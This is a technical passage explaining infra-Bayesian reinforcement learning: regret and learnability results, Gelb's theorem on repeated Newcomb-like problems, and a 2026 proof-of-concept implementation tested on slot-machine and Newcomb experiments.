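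### Regret and learnability

Kosoy and Appel measure how well an infra-Bayesian agent has learned by its *regret*. For a policy π, a hypothesis Θ and a utility function U, regret is

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of E_Θ(π*)(U) − E_Θ(π)(U).

Both expected values are worst cases, so regret is the difference between the best value that any policy can guarantee under Θ and the value that π guarantees.

A family of hypotheses is *learnable* if some rule for choosing a policy, given only the discount factor γ, brings the regret on every hypothesis in the family to zero as γ approaches 1. The rule doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so the agent has to learn this from experience. A patient agent loses little by taking time to learn, unless exploring can do permanent damage. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to a reward of 0 forever, and two hypotheses disagree about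 which is which. Whichever door the agent opens, its regret is close to 1 under one of the hypotheses, so the pair is not learnable.

Kosoy and Appel state in Proposition 12 that if a family of hypotheses is learnable, any agent that is optimal for a prior over the family learns it, provided the prior gives every hypothesis some weight. Such an agent explores as much as it needs to, so a designer doesn't need to write a separate exploration strategy.

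The proof uses the fact that the agent maximises its worst-case value averaged over the prior. The best possible value under each hypothesis is fixed, so maximising this average is the same as minimising average regret. Because the family is learnable, some policies bring the average regret to zero as γ approaches 1, and the optimal agent must do at least as well. If it kept a regret of 0.2 on a hypothesis with 1% prior weight, its average regret would never fall below 0.002, and it would not be optimal.

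The same argument shows that regret on a hypothesis is at most the average regret divided by that hypothesis's weight. If the average regret is 0.0001, for example, regret is at most 0.01 on a hypothesis with a weight of 1% and at most 0.1 on one with a weight of 0.1%. The guarantee is therefore weaker for hypotheses that the agent initially considers unlikely.

A reader of Gelb's introduction to the theory asked what could justify such a prior. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of distributions because it can't describe its world exactly, yet it assigns exact probabilities to the sets. Kosoy replied that some hypothesis in the family probably describes part of the truth. A designer can start from a prior that favours simple theories, replace each theory with a vaguer one that is easier to compute with, and keep the original weights.

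An agent with zero regret in this sense may still do much worse than the best policy. In Aryal and colleagues' slot machine, the first arm wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Always pulling the second arm has zero regret because no policy guarantees more than 0.4 per pull. But if the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, this policy earns 0.3 less per pull on average than always pulling the first arm.

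Minimax regret would count that loss, but Kosoy rejects this criterion because it combines badly with learning. The closest existing approach, designed for slot machines with an adversary, implicitly assumes that the adversary doesn't react to the agent. According to Kosoy, extending that approach to worlds whose state changes with the agent's actions makes learning statistically intractable.

### Gelb's theorem on repeated problems

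Proposition 12 covers learning a hypothesis, but a hypothesis about a predictor contains contradictions that never happen. So an agent could do well according to the hypothesis but badly against the real predictor. Gelb's 2025 theorem gives conditions under which this mismatch does not occur in the long run.

In the theorem, the agent repeatedly plays a Newcombian problem ν that lasts a fixed number of steps. There are finitely many actions and observations, and the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1. The total loss discounts later rounds by γ, as in the earlier formula for utility.

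Let M be Gelb's model of the repeated game, in which Murphy chooses a new prediction for each round and probability disappears when the agent contradicts it. If ν is pseudocausal, two things hold as γ approaches 1:

- The lowest worst-case loss in M approaches the lowest loss in ν.
- If the agent's loss in M approaches the minimum, its loss in ν also approaches the minimum.

One half of the proof shows that the worst-case loss in M can't be lower than L*, the lowest expected loss in a single round of ν. Murphy can always predict the agent correctly, and M then behaves exactly like the real problem.

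For the other half, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy in every round. Murphy can push the agent's loss in a round above L* only with a false prediction. Under pseudocausality, a false prediction that the agent could never refute would lead to a loss no higher than L*, so any prediction that pushes the loss above L* has some chance of being refuted. Since Murphy has only finitely many relevant options, there is a number α below 1 such that every harmful round ends in a contradiction with probability at least 1 − α.

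If Murphy makes m rounds harmful, at most αᵐ of the probability remains, so the expected loss is at most αᵐ. There is also a limit on how much m rounds can matter. Even if each costs the maximum of 1 and they all come at the start, when discounting is weakest, the total loss is at most

1 − γᵐ + γᵐL*.

A few harmful rounds hardly matter to a patient agent, and many of them leave almost no probability. For L* = 0 and α = 0.99, combining the two limits gives a maximum loss of about 0.16 when γ is 0.999, 0.033 when γ is 0.9999 and 0.005 when γ is 0.99999. So the agent may need to care about tens of thousands of rounds for the guarantee to be strong.

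Without pseudocausality, α can equal 1 and the argument fails. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, Murphy can leave the large box empty in every round without risking a contradiction. Gelb observes that an agent can then have low regret in M whether or not it would take both boxes if it found the large one full, and in either case it learns to expect an empty box.

Together, the two results imply that if M belongs to a learnable family and has positive weight in the prior, a sufficiently patient agent does nearly as well as the best policy for the real problem. Kosoy adds that the agent doesn't have to play exactly the same game each time, as long as it gradually receives enough information to identify the game.

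Neither result shows that a broad family of models of predictors is learnable, and neither provides a practical algorithm. In the exchange with the critical reader, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet, not a concrete algorithm. At the time, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for models like M, though Kosoy thought one very likely existed. Even ordinary problems with hidden states are very hard to solve exactly.

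### How the 2026 implementation works

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles *stateless* problems with finitely many outcomes. In each round, the agent makes one choice and receives a reward, and the choice doesn't affect its later options.

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many scaled and shifted distributions, but most of them never determine the worst case. The program stores only the corner points of the set that can do so. It builds beliefs in three ways:

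- **A single distribution** describes an environment the agent knows exactly.
- **A weighted mixture** represents ordinary uncertainty, as in Bayesian reasoning.
- **An unweighted union** represents Knightian uncertainty, and Murphy picks its worst member.

Unions and mixtures can be nested inside each other. For a slot machine, the program also records how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often it has won, and uses these counts to update the probabilities.

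In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a finite list, which can include randomized policies. It picks the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy. After seeing the result, the agent updates each stored point with the rule that tracks the branches that did not happen. This update creates no new corner points, so the number of stored points does not grow.

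As a check, the researchers gave the agent a single mixture with no Knightian uncertainty and compared it with a Bayesian agent that had the same prior. The two agents behaved identically in four slot-machine problems.

### Worst-case regret

The main test of Knightian uncertainty is the same two-armed slot machine. Regret here means the loss compared with the best arm in the real environment. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, so its average regret is at most 0.3 per pull. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have an average regret of 0.5 per pull when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

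Each classical agent in this comparison was certain that the truth lay at one corner of the allowed range, and some of these beliefs lead an agent to choose the first arm. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would do exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the experiment does not show that every Bayesian agent does worse. It also involves no meaningful learning, since past pulls give no information about the next one.

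The agent does learn in a second experiment. One arm wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to it. Some of the Bayesian agents are greedy and take the action with the highest expected reward. The others use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw a possible world from their beliefs and act as if it were real.

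| Real chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 8.0% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 64.5% | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
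| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and does far better than one that wrongly considers the world safe. When the world really is safe, its caution leads it to pull the worse arm. Each such pull adds 0.4 to its regret, so the median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 of them. Because the agent rarely pulls the better arm, it gets little evidence that the arm is harmless.

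The Bayesian failure also requires the agent to start out very confident that the world is safe. The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull in risky worlds, which would reduce the better arm's average reward from 0.7 to −9.3. A greedy agent that knew which arm was better would then avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. A prior of 1% is below that threshold, but a Bayesian agent with moderate doubts about safety would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one.

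### The Newcomb experiment

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p, and a useless one predicts it half the time. Wrong predictions are ordinary outcomes in this experiment, which doesn't use Nirvana or remove any probability after a wrong prediction. An agent that one-boxes when the predictor predicted two-boxing gets $0, and an agent that two-boxes when the predictor predicted one-boxing gets $11.

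If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the opaque box is full with probability q, its average reward is 10q + (1 − p) dollars, because a full box is worth $10 and two-boxing always adds $1. With a predictor of accuracy α, always one-boxing earns 20α − 11 dollars more than always two-boxing, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better when it is below. With a 90% accurate predictor, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested and earned the corresponding reward.

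The agent does not learn any of this behaviour. The researchers give it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way its policy affects the prediction, and they state that there is nothing to learn in this setting. The agent's beliefs do not change between rounds. Because the accuracy is known, each policy leads to a single distribution over outcomes, so Murphy has nothing to choose. The agent calculates the expected reward of each policy, and any expected-reward maximiser with the same model and policies would make the same choice.

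The result confirms that the program can represent an environment that responds to a policy. It doesn't test whether an imaginary payoff can make an agent one-box when its hypotheses contain only ordinary environments. To test that, the program would need to leave the prediction to Murphy and give contradictions their special value. If that value were infinite, the program would also have to exclude random policies.

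Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in two other problems from Bell and colleagues: the version of Death in Damascus with a reward of 5 for being caught in Aleppo, and a coordination game in which the agent meets an opponent that follows the same policy. In the coordination game, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, so a value-based learner can get stuck there and earn half of what it could. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because it compares whole policies using a model of how the opponent responds, whereas the value-based learner uses only the rewards it receives.

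The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and does not allow negative weights. Its worst-case regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step decision problems as the main goal for future work, some of which is already under way. These would include XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, where the agent observes something before it acts and infra-Bayesian and evidential agents choose differently.
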